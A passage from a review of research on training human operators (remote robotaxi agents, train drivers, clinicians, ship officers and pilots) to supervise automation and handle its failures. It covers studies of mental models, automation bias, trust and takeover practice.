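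Both groups then had the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. They took one test immediately afterwards, another in which they were free to find shortcuts, and a third a week later. Across the three tests, the group given the explanation used a correct procedure 80% of the time, compared with 67% for the group without it. After a week the gap was smaller, at about 79% compared with 71%. The explanation had a larger effect on efficiency. In the final test, people who knew how the device worked took a shortcut 48% of the time when one existed, compared with 16% for the others.

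The explanation took 19 minutes to learn and saved about 13 minutes of practice, so the group that received it spent longer in training overall. The extra time seems worthwhile if the knowledge lasts, but not if operators need only a few fixed procedures.

The group without the explanation had practised all eight malfunctions and been corrected after each wrong step, but still rarely found the shortcuts. Practising faults evidently does not always teach people how a machine works when the instructor supplies the right response each time. A remote supervisor who rehearses faults from a checklist could likewise finish the course without understanding the system.

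Understanding the device did not help with every fault. When the main accumulator's light was on but the phasers did not fire, the phasers had to be broken, and switching to the other accumulator was pointless. Most people in both groups switched anyway. In the final test, only 11% of the group with the explanation (about two people) and 21% of the group without it (about four) handled this fault correctly. Kieras and Bovair thought that participants had merged the malfunction procedures they had rehearsed, including the one for this fault, into a single rule of trying the other accumulator whenever the first did not work.

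The explanation also seems to have made people give up too early. In the group given the explanation, about 28% of the 174 errors were failures to press the first firing button because people had wrongly concluded that the device could not work. In the other group, this accounted for 5% of 300 errors. People who reason confidently from an incomplete mental model can therefore do worse than if they simply tried the control.

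In a second experiment, participants had to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. Those with the explanation reasoned from it and found the procedures in almost the shortest possible time. The others tried controls until something worked, and reached similarly correct procedures with much more effort. Trial and error on a harmless panel only wastes time, but a supervisor cannot experiment like this with a ship approaching a quay.

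In *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras concluded that people needed specific facts from which they could infer the exact procedure, and that it did not matter whether they knew the system's overall function or the principles behind it. His computer model of this reasoning predicted longer pauses before actions that required more inference, and the participants' response times supported it. A shore operator, for example, might learn that radar and camera pictures reach her over the same link. If both vanish at once, she can infer that the link is the more likely fault, which a lecture on how radar works would not help her do.

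### Missed faults and wrong diagnoses

Psychologists in Berlin studied automation failures using AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Software keeps oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits. When something breaks, a diagnostic aid raises an alarm, identifies the fault and recommends a repair. The participant supervises both the software and the aid while doing two small side tasks. She can check the aid against tank levels, gas flows and graphs, but each reading appears only when she clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds. The work is much like remote supervision, because she knows the machine only through a screen and must decide which data to open.

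In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared being told about failures of a diagnostic aid with experiencing them. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one for not following instructions. All the students practised finding and managing faults by hand for four hours, and were told that the aid could fail and that they should check it. One group then trained with an aid that detected all ten faults. For the other group, the aid missed two of the ten, and the experimenter told participants after each 20-minute unit how well they had detected faults.

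The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. At the first miss, 80% of the students who had only heard about failures did not respond before the system reached an extreme state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. The groups were small, so these percentages represent roughly eight people and two. The students who had experienced misses in training were also more watchful before any miss occurred in the test. While the aid reported no fault, they opened about 19 readings a minute, and the other group opened about 14.

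By the second miss, the difference had almost disappeared, at 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned from a single failure during the test what the second group had learned in training. Training therefore helped only with the first failure, but that benefit still matters because a first failure could involve a school bus.

Remote supervisors may also find it harder to learn from failures on the job than these students did in AutoCAMS. There, an undetected fault eventually pushes a reading far enough outside its limits for anyone to notice. If a robotaxi misreads a scene but drives on without requesting help or causing harm, no remote agent learns of the error. An agent could be on duty during many such failures and still be unprepared for the first one that causes harm.

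Students who had experienced missed faults in training handled the wrong diagnosis no better than the others. Both groups checked about 60% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's advice, and 74% of participants ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. With only 23 participants, a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected. Manzey, Bahner and Hüper had found the opposite pattern in an earlier experiment, reported in 2006. People who had experienced wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. The finding about watching the system came from an exploratory analysis, so it is more convincing alongside the later experiment than on its own.

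Bahner and colleagues therefore recommended that training include failures of each function of the automation. For a robotaxi agent, a wrong diagnosis corresponds to a car sending a misleading description of the scene with its request for help, and a missed fault corresponds to a car failing to send a request when it should. Practice with misleading requests probably won't make agents watch for cars that fail to send one, which an agent responsible for 43 cars could hardly do anyway. Someone who continuously monitors one ship has more reason to practise with faults that trigger no alarm.

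In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested wrong diagnoses with 88 engineering students. Participants first had to pass a skills test, and they too heard that the aid was imperfect. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the experiment was wrong. It then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end. The other half saw their first wrong diagnosis at the end.

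Two of the 44 people who experienced an early failure (4.5%) accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who did not (20.4%). The difference is statistically significant, but only just under Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts (p ≈ 0.049). The early failure came at the start of the experimental session, not in a separate course, so the result does not show how long its effect would last. After 20 correct diagnoses, the people who had experienced it were still checking more than the others.

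The number of correct diagnoses before the wrong one had no significant effect, although the researchers had expected a longer run to make people less careful. Among people without an early failure, 27% accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones and 14% after 20, which is if anything the opposite of what the researchers expected.

Checking more thoroughly does not guarantee that an operator takes in what she sees. Of the 11 people who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the necessary readings and five had opened them all. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown, four of those five seemed to have looked without taking anything in. A company that records which camera views its agents open should be cautious about inferring what they noticed, because an agent may have had the stop arms on her screen without registering them.

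The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* gives a more pessimistic view of training. It concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, in which people rely on an aid's output instead of searching for information themselves. Experts are susceptible as well as novices. The Berlin experiments are compatible with much of this, because exposure to automation failures during training reduced errors but did not eliminate them. Practice with failing automation also differs from simple practice. But the review links complacency to competing tasks, which failure exercises do not reduce, so an agent who checks carefully in a quiet classroom could stop checking when six cars are waiting.

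### Practising takeovers in a car

In experiments with drivers, the car usually detects that it has reached a limit and signals the driver to take over. The driver has to respond but does not have to discover that something is wrong. Remote drivers who take over from an automated vehicle have to do both.

Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi (2020), in *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars*, divided 84 people into four groups. One group received no introduction to automated driving. Another spent about an hour with text and videos. The other two used a virtual-reality headset for about the same time and practised taking over, one with a handheld game controller and the other with a steering wheel and pedals. All three introductions covered the same topics, including the system's limits and how overtrust affects drivers.

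Before driving, all participants answered 15 questions about the automation. Scores averaged 32% with no introduction, 46% after the video, 63% after virtual reality with the game controller and 66% after virtual reality with the wheel. The difference between the two virtual-reality groups was not significant. Participants then drove a simulator with three screens while a nature documentary played on a tablet. In each of three blocks, they received one request to take over because a vehicle was blocking the lane.

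| Introduction | Knowledge score | Time to take over at the first blocked lane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 4.6 seconds |
| Text and video | 46% | 3.7 seconds |
| Virtual reality with game controller | 63% | 2.9 seconds |
| Virtual reality with wheel and pedals | 66% | 2.8 seconds |

The groups ranked in the same order for knowledge and speed, but better understanding may not explain the faster reactions, because the virtual-reality groups had also practised the response that the test required. Ebnali and colleagues also did not compare an introduction that included the automation's limits with one that left them out. They concluded that experiencing automation failures in training may reduce the drop in performance at the first failure, but the experiment mainly shows that interactive practice with announced limits works better than watching such practice.

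People who had practised with the steering wheel kept the car steadier in its lane after the first critical takeover than any other group. They knew no more than those who had used the game controller, so their steadier driving probably came from practising the movements rather than from better understanding. The advantage disappeared after the second critical takeover, and the wheel group reported more dizziness and disorientation during training.

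Differences in reaction time among the trained groups also disappeared after the first takeover, much as the difference between the AutoCAMS groups had disappeared by the second miss. The type of introduction had no significant overall effect on the minimum time to collision, a more direct measure of safety that shows how close drivers came to hitting something. The test of first takeover times appears to include only 72 of the 84 participants, although the researchers reported missing data for only three.

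The researchers gave the knowledge test only before the drive, so it could not show whether three takeovers had corrected the mistaken beliefs of people with no introduction. Ebnali and colleagues concluded that these people learned about automation by experiencing it. Their evidence is that these people reacted faster and trusted the car more, but they may have learned only what the warning sounded like.

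Pradhan and colleagues found that text-based training produced the greater improvement, which seems to conflict with the advantage found for virtual reality. However, the two experiments used different systems and materials, and text may prepare people well for written questions. Training designers therefore have reason to try well-written text before buying headsets, and to test trainees with something other than a written quiz.

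### Better understanding, lower trust or more practice

People who perform better after training with automation failures may understand the automation better, trust it less or have more practice at responding. Each explanation calls for different training. If the improvement comes from understanding, trainees need to see varied failures and learn what caused them. If it comes from lower trust, a few alarming examples might be enough. If it comes from practice, trainers could announce every fault in advance and drill the response.

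| Explanation | What should follow if it is right | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Better understanding | People predict the automation's behaviour in cases they have not practised, and check mainly where it is weak | Kieras and Bovair kept practice the same for both groups, and people with an explanation still performed better. They did not vary exposure to failures |
| Lower trust | People check everything more, including functions that have never failed, and reject more good advice | Bahner and colleagues found more checking only for the function that had failed. Ebnali and colleagues found faster takeovers with higher trust |
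| More practice at responding | People act faster or more smoothly but predict no better | Ebnali and colleagues found steadier steering after practice with a wheel, with no significant gain in knowledge |

General distrust is a poor explanation for the AutoCAMS results. If participants had come to distrust the whole aid after it missed faults, they should have checked its diagnoses more carefully, but they did not. They may have distrusted only the alarm. This is hard to distinguish from understanding the aid, because a participant who correctly believes that the alarm sometimes misses faults also has a reason to distrust it.

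Practice could also explain part of the result. The students who encountered misses in training had to find two faults without an alarm and received feedback. The others had practised finding faults by hand on the first day, but not while an aid was running. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed a third group that practised finding the same two faults knowing that the aid was switched off.

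Students in the AutoCAMS experiment could learn that the aid sometimes failed, but little about when it would. The misses came suddenly, and Bahner and colleagues describe no conditions that a student could have used to predict them. Failures in the field can often be predicted from conditions such as smoke, floodwater or a weak signal. It would therefore be more useful for a robotaxi agent to know in which scenes the car is likely to make mistakes than to know only that it sometimes makes them. Whether experiencing failures teaches this is still an open question.

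Researchers can partly separate suspicion from better judgement by counting the good advice that people reject. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such decisions, uses two proportions. H is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects, and F is the share of right ones that she rejects. Her ability to tell them apart is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose an aid makes 1,000 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and training changes an operator in one of two ways.

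| Invented figures | Before training | After training, more suspicious | After training, better judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected (H) | 28% | 64% | 64% |
| Right recommendations rejected (F) | 0.5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Ability to tell them apart (d′) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 10 | About 7 | About 4 | About 4 |
| Right recommendations rejected, out of 990 | About 5 | About 50 | About 5 |

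Both kinds of trained operator would get the same score on a test that counted only the wrong recommendations they accepted. Reichenbach and colleagues measured automation bias this way, so their main result cannot distinguish them. The suspicious operator prevents about four more errors than before but rejects 45 more good recommendations. This might be acceptable if a rejection only makes a car wait in a quiet street, but not if the car is blocking an ambulance.

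A higher d′ would not answer the question either. A distrustful operator may open more data and so judge better, and practice at diagnosing faults could also improve her judgement. Researchers can rule out the first explanation by showing every operator the same data. To address the second, they need scenes in which skill at finding faults does not help and operators can answer correctly only by using their knowledge of the automation.

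### When operators trust the automation too little

Trust falls quickly after a failure and recovers slowly. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, trust fell sharply after the early wrong diagnosis and was still low after five correct ones. It rose over the next ten but never reached the level seen in people who had not met a failure. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch likewise found in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012) that failures had stronger effects than experience of a reliable aid.

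Lower trust did little visible harm in AutoCAMS. People with an early failure opened 97% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others, and took no measurably longer to decide. But each check took only a click, and participants had only one system to supervise. If a remote agent normally answers a request in 20 seconds, and new doubts about the car add ten seconds to each answer, she can handle 120 requests an hour instead of 180. During a surge like the San Francisco blackout, the added time would keep other cars waiting longer.

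People who had experienced an early failure kept checking thoroughly even as their trust recovered, so the habit of checking may outlast the distrust. The evidence is limited, because their trust stayed below the other group's throughout and their checking was already close to the maximum.

In the driving experiment, people who had practised in virtual reality trusted the car more after the first block than those with no introduction, and their ratings hardly changed afterwards. Trust in the untrained group rose from 3.7 to 5.2 over the three blocks, and by the end the groups no longer differed. The kind of failure may explain the contrast with AutoCAMS. The car worked as intended when it announced its limit and gave the driver ten seconds to respond, whereas the AutoCAMS aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Trainers should therefore not expect practice with announced limits to make operators more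 sceptical. It could make them too confident that the car will always announce its limits.

Failures also have to be far more frequent in training than in service, or trainees would hardly meet any. The AutoCAMS aid missed a fifth of the faults in training. A robotaxi agent whose exercises contained wrong suggestions at that rate might reasonably conclude that a fifth of real suggestions were wrong too. Instructors can tell her the rate in service, if the company knows it, and include long stretches in which the automation is right. They can also score unnecessary rejections as errors, so that trainees can't pass by rejecting every suggestion.

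A company could test what its remote supervisors learn from practising with failures by randomly assigning them to four groups. The first is told that the automation can fail, the second reads a specific account of when and why it fails, the third encounters the same failures in a simulator, and the fourth practises the responses with every fault announced beforehand. All four groups then see new scenes, including many in which the automation is right, and predict what the automation will do before they act. If the third group predicts better than the second, its members learned something about the automation from experiencing the failures that they could not have learned from the written account. If the third group only rejects more of the automation's suggestions, whether right or wrong, the simulator practice has mostly made its members more suspicious.

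## Evidence from train drivers, clinicians and ships' officers

Studies of working professionals rarely separate the effects of better understanding from those of greater suspicion or more practice. Railway staff in Hong Kong handled a staged emergency better after a course on abnormal situations, but the course was mainly about teamwork, and the drill did not test their beliefs about the trains' automation. Researchers in Berlin had people take over a simulated train from a desk, which is closer to the remote supervisor's job, but judged the training by what the trainees thought of it. In shipping, researchers have measured how well officers supervise a self-steering ship, but not whether training improves their performance.

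### A railway emergency drill in Hong Kong

*Rail Human Factor Training* (Tsang, 2007) described a three-day course for 120 drivers, station controllers and traffic controllers on Hong Kong's West Rail line. The course adapted crew resource management training, which airlines use to improve teamwork and communication in emergencies. Staff attended lectures, watched videos and worked in teams through simulated emergencies and abnormal operations. Trainers gave them feedback based on computer logs, video and voice recordings.

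The railway then held an emergency drill with the police, fire and hospital services, and Tsang compared a trained group with a control group. The trained group handled the incident better, with stronger teamwork and communication. When trained staff analysed incidents, they also recalled and considered more of the human factors involved.

Few other railway studies have a control group and a test that differs from the training exercises. Some of the participants were traffic controllers, who normally work at a distance, running the line from a control centre. But observers judged how well the teams performed, and observers who know which team took the course may see the teamwork they expect. A drill also tests whole teams, so if each group goes through it only once, one good team leader could account for the difference.

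The course combined lessons on teamwork with practice in emergencies, so we cannot tell from the drill which of them helped. Neither is likely to have taught staff much about automation, such as when an automatic train will brake. Tsang believed that the course had improved performance across West Rail, but wrote that proving its effectiveness would take more time.

### Learning from incidents in Japan

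*Practical System for Implementing Vocational Training Program for Improving Train Driver Skills* (Endoh and Omino, 2013) describes a system developed at Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute. It was designed to help drivers look back objectively, after a simulator exercise, on their actions and state of mind during the abnormal situation. Endoh and Omino considered this review very important. They tried the system with 20 people who had driving experience and concluded that it worked.

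The institute later developed a communication course for train dispatchers, who work at a distance. It included risk scenarios and a list of 45 points to remember. The institute reported that trials with working dispatchers had confirmed that the course was effective.

Remote supervisors could benefit from both kinds of training. A robotaxi agent who rushed her answer because six cars were waiting needs to recognise that she rushed. But she could describe her own reactions accurately and still be wrong about what the car does with her answer, so doing well at reflection or communication is not evidence of a better mental model of the system.

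*Development of human factors training tool for rail operators* (Kusukami, 2017) describes an East Japan Railway Company (JR East) tool meant to help staff better understand why emergency procedures are necessary and which human weaknesses cause errors in abnormal situations. Kieras and Bovair's experiments suggest that explaining a procedure helps when the reasons given are specific facts about the equipment. A general account of human error would not help a remote driver work out whether the brakes or the data link had failed.

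After an event involving human error, JR East's crew depots also run abnormal-situation training designed to prevent that kind of event. According to the company's *Research on how to train crew members to respond to emergency situations*, similar events have kept occurring. The training may have prevented some events, since nobody knows how many there would have been without it. But the recurrence should worry any company that plans to deal with each incident by adding an exercise about it, as a robotaxi company might after Austin.

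One possible reason is that the exercises test too little. *Design and Evaluation Methods for Non-Technical Skills Training for Shinkansen Train Crew* (Takayasu, Chiba and Fujishiro, 2026) describes how drivers of JR East's high-speed trains currently practise handling a vehicle fault. The driver has to notice a warning light, open the manual at the right page, follow the procedure and report to the dispatcher and the conductor. In the current exercise, these two colleagues generally make no mistakes. In the redesigned exercise, the dispatcher repeats the car number and the type of fault incorrectly, and the driver has to notice the mistake and explain the correction.

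Takayasu and colleagues designed this partly because of an analysis of JR East incidents since fiscal year 2019. Among the contributing factors that involved non-technical skills, such as communication and decision-making, about 81% were errors in situation awareness. Some of these errors may have been false beliefs about the equipment rather than lapses in attention. For example, a driver might ignore a warning light because he thinks it clears itself.

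Takayasu and colleagues reasonably expect their method to improve how crews handle abnormal situations, and the wrong repeat-back is a good test of whether a driver is listening. However, neither the expected improvement nor the test is a measured effect of training.

### Taking over a train from a desk

In *Remote control concept for automated trains as a fallback system*, Cogan and Milius (2023) studied people who took over an automated train from a remote workstation. The 26 participants were seven train drivers, 11 signallers or dispatchers, and eight students or members of the railway department at Berlin's Technical University. Half were randomly assigned to an online course that covered video delay, limited camera views and the difficulty of judging speed and distance, and explained how to use the workstation.

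Participants then supervised a simulated train. After two or three minutes, a sensor failed and the screens displayed the fault and the instructions. Participants took control and drove to a station at no more than 40 km/h. Each session lasted about 45 minutes and included two periods of supervision and two of driving. An experimenter in the room switched the train between automatic and manual modes, so participants had no real automation to learn about.

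Cogan and Milius randomly assigned half the participants to take the course, which gave them a good basis for testing it. They paused the simulation after the first drive to ask seven questions about the situation, and they measured workload. But they compared the results by profession, not between trained and untrained participants. Their evidence about the course comes from a questionnaire that only the trained half answered.

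These participants gave the course an average of 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. Cogan and Milius found this significantly higher than 2.5, a lenient comparison because the scale's midpoint is 3. Most participants agreed that the course had increased their awareness and understanding, and the researchers concluded that the training "achieved increased awareness and understanding of the system".

The questionnaire recorded what people thought of their own understanding, so it does not support that conclusion. A trainee who has learned that video can arrive late may feel she understands delay but still be unable to tell a late picture from a current one. Comparing the trained and untrained halves on the seven questions would have been a better test, though with 13 people in each group it could reliably have detected only a very large difference, of about 1.1 standard deviations. The questions measured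 situation awareness, so even a clear advantage would not have shown that the trained half knew more about how the automation fails.

The course was a presentation, so a good result would have supported explaining limitations to people, but not having people practise dealing with them. The sensor failure was also one of the easier kinds to handle, because the workstation reported it and gave the cause and instructions, whereas Scholtz's operators were slowed by unexplained requests. The participants in Berlin seem to have noticed what was missing, since some asked for training in how to look after passengers and staff in an emergency.

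The NS drivers in the Netherlands trained on a real train. Braakman and colleagues gave each driver a written briefing, a 30-minute talk and three coached runs of about ten minutes, with less help each time. Every remote driver took the course, so nobody can tell how much of their quick progress came from the training rather than from ordinary driving experience. Some drivers had volunteered, and some had been safety drivers in earlier remote-driving tests, so the group may have learned faster than typical drivers would.

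Some drivers seemed comfortable within minutes, while others stayed nervous or very attentive for a long time. The trainers suggested that drivers might need different amounts of supervision before they felt confident. But confidence is a poor measure of readiness. The driver who mistook a red signal for yellow said he had been overconfident, and a nervous driver might have checked the signal again.

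People experienced in remote driving had recommended that the practical lessons include unpleasant surprises, such as a brake shoe left on the track, but NS postponed incident training.

### How the level of automation changes a driver's response

An American experiment shows that drivers may respond differently to the same failure depending on how much of the driving is automated. Lanzilotta and Sheridan (2005), in *Human Factors Phase III*, taught 12 students to drive a simulated high-speed train in a six-hour course. Each then drove three sessions of three hours, one with full manual control, one with cruise control and automatic station stops, and one with an autopilot. During the sessions, the brakes or a traction motor failed, or an obstruction appeared at a level crossing.

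Response times to the brake and motor failures varied to a significantly different degree with cruise control than under manual control or the autopilot. Lanzilotta and Sheridan thought the students were watching the track more and the instrument panel less, and so were less attentive to faults shown on the panel. The level of automation did not significantly affect how quickly students responded to an obstruction, or how accurately they responded to any of the three emergencies.

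All the students took the same course, so the experiment did not test training and is no evidence that practising with failures helps. They also sat in a simulated driver's cab, not at a remote desk. The experiment does suggest that drivers should practise at the level of automation they will use in service, because a driver trained only under manual control might not discover that cruise control draws her attention away from the panel.

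*Effects of Control Automation on Operator Attention and Risk Probability* (Marinakos, 1997) reports an experiment from the same research programme. Marinakos made emergencies extremely rare to recreate the boredom of a long journey. People using the autopilot detected the most emergencies, and their performance declined least over time. When Marinakos paused the simulation to test their situation awareness, they generally did better than people using manual or cruise control, but knew less about the train's speed. They also experienced more stress when they had to react to an obstruction.

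These results seem to contradict Bainbridge's view that people are bad at monitoring. One explanation is that people had little to do except monitor when using the autopilot, but still had to choose a speed when using cruise control. However, the sessions were short compared with a career, and Lanzilotta and Sheridan's students gained or lost points for how they handled emergencies. At least one of Marinakos's participants also worked in his laboratory. A driver who has watched an autopilot for five years without a serious failure may be much less alert.

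The *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Europe's Rail, 2026) examined the change from driving a train to supervising one that accelerates and brakes by itself. Its Swedish analysis found that working drivers would be more exposed to boredom, fatigue and loss of skill. This was a desk study, so it gives good reasons for refresher training but cannot show how quickly skills fade or how much practice would preserve them.

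A simulation in the Netherlands for the same report included traffic and network controllers as well as drivers. The controllers' workload increased because information from the automated trains did not fit their systems and procedures. An exercise that trains only the driver would miss this problem, particularly if an instructor plays a controller who always has time to answer.

Trainers also need to know what good performance looks like. *Evaluating Train Drivers' Performance to Inform the Development of Automatic Train Operation* (Cogan, Bosch and colleagues, 2025) reports how quickly 43 participants in a cab simulator reacted to objects on the track. The object's size, its contrast with the background and the train's speed all affected reaction times. The researchers wanted a benchmark for automatic trains, but trainers could also use one to avoid blaming a trainee for missing an object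 that few experienced drivers would see in time. They would have to repeat the measurements at the remote desk, where compressed video may hide objects that are visible from a cab.

### Clinical emergencies and faulty machines

Simulator practice generally improves resuscitation scores, so clinicians will probably handle a rehearsed emergency better than one they have never practised. But a patient's collapse is a different event from a failure of automation. The trainees in the trials that Zeng and colleagues reviewed were learning to treat a patient, and their scores don't measure whether they understood a ventilator or an automatic drug pump any better.

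Overconfidence like that of Massoth's medical students could lead a doctor to reject a machine's good advice if she overrates her own judgement, or to accept its bad advice if she overrates the machine.

Some clinical emergencies begin with an equipment fault. An anaesthetist may have to work out whether a falling reading comes from the patient or from a loose sensor. If a surgical robot stops during an operation, the surgeon has to decide whether to restart it or continue by hand, and the team at the table may have to move the robot's arms out of the way. Resuscitation practice covers none of these decisions, so results from it are a poor substitute for trials involving equipment faults or robot-assisted surgery.

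The results are no better as a guide to remote intensive care, where a doctor cannot start chest compressions or check a drug pump's sensor herself. Trainers could test the doctor with two cases that show the same readings on her screen, one with a slipped sensor and one with a worsening patient. They would ask her to predict what the pump will do next and to tell the nurse by telephone which check to make. Her predictions would show whether she understood the pump, and the call would show whether she could use that knowledge from a distance.

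### Supervising a ship that steers itself

Officers who supervise an autonomous ship have to recognise when to leave it alone. A Norwegian simulator experiment tested this skill in seven second-year deck officers, using eight traffic scenarios based on real ferry crossings in a fjord. In each scenario, the navigation system warned the officer of a possible conflict with another ship and displayed the manoeuvre it planned on a chart. The officer came to the bridge and had one to two minutes to decide whether to take over before the manoeuvre began. Independent experts judged that the officer should intervene in half of the scenarios.

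The officers did well in simple traffic, where they could easily see why the system had chosen its manoeuvre, but worse in complex traffic. All seven intervened correctly in one scenario, but in another, five took over when they should not have. In that scenario, a ferry had given way to a cruise ship although the collision rules required the ferry to keep its course, so the officers had some reason to be uneasy.

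One officer intervened in all four scenarios that required it, but also in three of the four where the system's plan was acceptable. If a real system made one bad plan in every 100 and the officer behaved the same way, the officer would catch the bad plan and override about 74 good ones. That might be tolerable on a single ship, but someone responsible for several would be steering one by hand while the others waited.

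The officers also rated how well they understood the system's reasoning, but these ratings had no clear relation to how often they intervened or were right. With only seven officers, the researchers could easily have missed a real relation. Still, the result is another reason to be wary of self-rated understanding, which was the main evidence for the online course in Berlin.

The experiment measured the officers' existing ability, not the effect of training. It also took place on a simulated ship's bridge, and the officers were not learning how real navigation software behaves, because the researchers had written the manoeuvres in advance. But the method would suit a training trial. Trainers could test officers at a shore desk, let half of them practise with the system's good and bad plans, and then test everyone again in new traffic situations.

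In a British exercise, teams of final-year cadets and more experienced navigators took charge of a simulated 393-metre container ship passing Land's End in fog. The researchers shifted the ship's satellite position another 300 metres east every two minutes, and nothing warned the teams of the error. Senior navigators noticed almost at once, but cadets and navigators with moderate experience took eight minutes on average, by which time the position was 1.2 km wrong.

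The cadets could have spotted the error sooner by overlaying the radar picture on the electronic chart, because the two coastlines would not have matched. But they tended to trust the information in front of them, and those who had doubts did not know how to check it. They needed to know that radar and satellite positioning are separate sources that can be compared. Training that only made them more suspicious would have done little good. A similar error happened at sea in 2023, when the ferry *Marco Polo* ran aground off Sweden after its captain and an officer relied too heavily on a faulty satellite position.

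The gap between cadets and senior navigators suggests that there is something worth teaching, but a short simulator course may not be able to teach what the senior navigators learned over years at sea. They were also on a simulated bridge, and a shore operator might find the comparison harder if the radar picture reached her late or not at all.

Castro's team (2022) ran simulator exercises in which pilotage teams faced false and jammed satellite signals. The teams that performed best had moderate trust in automation, and the researchers attributed their success mainly to following structured response procedures. This finding is in some tension with Bainbridge's objection to drilling operators to follow instructions. A procedure may work well for a known kind of failure, such as a false position, and poorly for one that nobody has anticipated.

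Recommendations for training remote ship operators go further than the evidence supports. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covered 100 studies of autonomous ships. It found that unsafe human actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies, and recommended high-fidelity simulators for operator training. It makes sense to practise handovers and emergencies, but the review did not test whether such simulators make operators better at either. Its search terms covered remote operators, situation awareness and displays but not training, so it is also a poor indication of how many training trials exist.

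### Performance, understanding and transfer by domain

None of the rail studies measured whether practising abnormal situations gave people a more accurate mental model of the automation, though they are the studies most likely to be miscited for the claim that it does. Cogan and Milius reported better understanding based on trainees' opinions, the staff in Tsang's study learned about human error, and Lanzilotta and Sheridan compared levels of automation. Resuscitation trials cannot support the claim either, because they tested how well people treat patients.

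| Domain | Were the participants remote? | Better performance after training | More accurate mental model | Transfer to real operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | Some: traffic controllers in Hong Kong, and people at remote desks in Berlin and Utrecht | Some evidence. Tsang's trained group did better in an emergency drill | No direct evidence. Cogan and Milius recorded trainees' opinions of their own understanding | Weak. Tsang believed that service had improved but wanted more time. NS used a real train, without incident training or a comparison group |
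| Medicine (resuscitation only) | No, they practised beside a manikin | Yes, in tests after simulator practice | Not measured. The tests concerned resuscitation, not automation | Not established. Zeng and colleagues still wanted evidence from actual resuscitations |
| Shipping | No, they worked on a simulated bridge | Not tested. The Norwegian and British exercises measured existing ability | Not tested. Norwegian officers' ratings of their own understanding had no clear relation to correct decisions | Not tested. Both exercises took place entirely in simulators |

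## Writing and running the scenarios

Practice with abnormal situations can correct a false belief about the automation only if the exercise exposes that belief. A trainee can handle a rehearsed fault by recognising the alarm and recalling the response, as people did with Kieras and Bovair's panel, without needing to know why the response works. If she also knows which fault is coming, she doesn't have to recognise it. Airline pilots in simulator training often have a good idea of what is about to fail, so studies of them help show what predictable practice leaves out.

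### Faults that pilots see coming

Casner, Geven and Williams reported in 2013 that airline pilots responded more slowly to abnormal events that came unexpectedly, and had difficulty applying procedures they had learned. Briefing pilots may not solve this. To recover from a stall, in which the wings lose lift, a pilot has to push the aircraft's nose down. *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* describes one scenario in which fewer than a quarter of the airline pilots strictly followed the recovery procedure from their briefing, and fewer than half kept the nose down until the warning stopped.

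Pilots can often guess what will happen in a simulator session from its pattern, according to Inside Science. A Dutch team tested less predictable practice. Twenty airline pilots flew 14 short runs in a simulator that behaved like a light twin-propeller aircraft, and in each run an engine or the rudder failed. The instructor told half the pilots the fault and the right response beforehand, and they then flew nearly the same run several times. The other half knew only that something would go wrong. They got the explanation after their first attempt, then flew a second version in which the fault might come at another moment or on the other side. The different faults also came in mixed order for this group. Both groups flew for about half an hour.

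Afterwards, all the pilots took off from an unfamiliar airport. The right engine gradually lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. As the plane slowed to land, the uneven thrust could overpower the controls, and the pilots had to work out for themselves how to prevent this. Nine of the ten pilots who had unpredictable practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten who had predictable practice. Three pilots in the predictable group added power when the plane stopped responding, which made things worse.

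The pilots whose practice was unpredictable found the events easier to understand, but they did not name the faults significantly faster. A test limited to naming the fault might therefore not have shown the difference between the groups. Naming the problem still matters. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study by Gillen in which 40 two-pilot crews flew startling scenarios, some after brief training. It reports that identifying the problem was the most important factor in a crew's success at high altitude.

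The Dutch team also surprised the pilots with a fault unrelated to the practice, an airspeed display that gradually went wrong. The two groups handled it about equally well. Varied practice had apparently taught pilots about uneven thrust, but not how to deal with surprises in general. Similarly, a remote supervisor who has practised with many kinds of obstacle may be no better prepared for a failed radio.

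The experiment was small, and the test came soon after the practice, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. The groups also differed in several ways, including variety, order, advance warning and the timing of the explanation. Any of these could have made the difference, so a cautious trainer would copy the full training method.

### From the cockpit to the remote desk

The pilots averaged more than 7,000 hours of flying. They flew the simulator by hand throughout each run and soon saw how the plane responded to any mistake. A robotaxi agent, by contrast, may have a few weeks' experience, join the scene after the car has stopped, press one button and never learn what happened next. No one has yet tested unpredictable and varied practice on these agents.

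Uneven thrust also follows fixed laws, so a pilot who understands them can predict what will happen in a situation she has never faced. An automated car's mistakes, however, may follow no rule that an operator could learn. Varied practice is most likely to help with failures that engineers can explain, such as a scanner that registers steam as a solid object. If engineers cannot predict when the software will fail, teaching operators which checks to make is more realistic.

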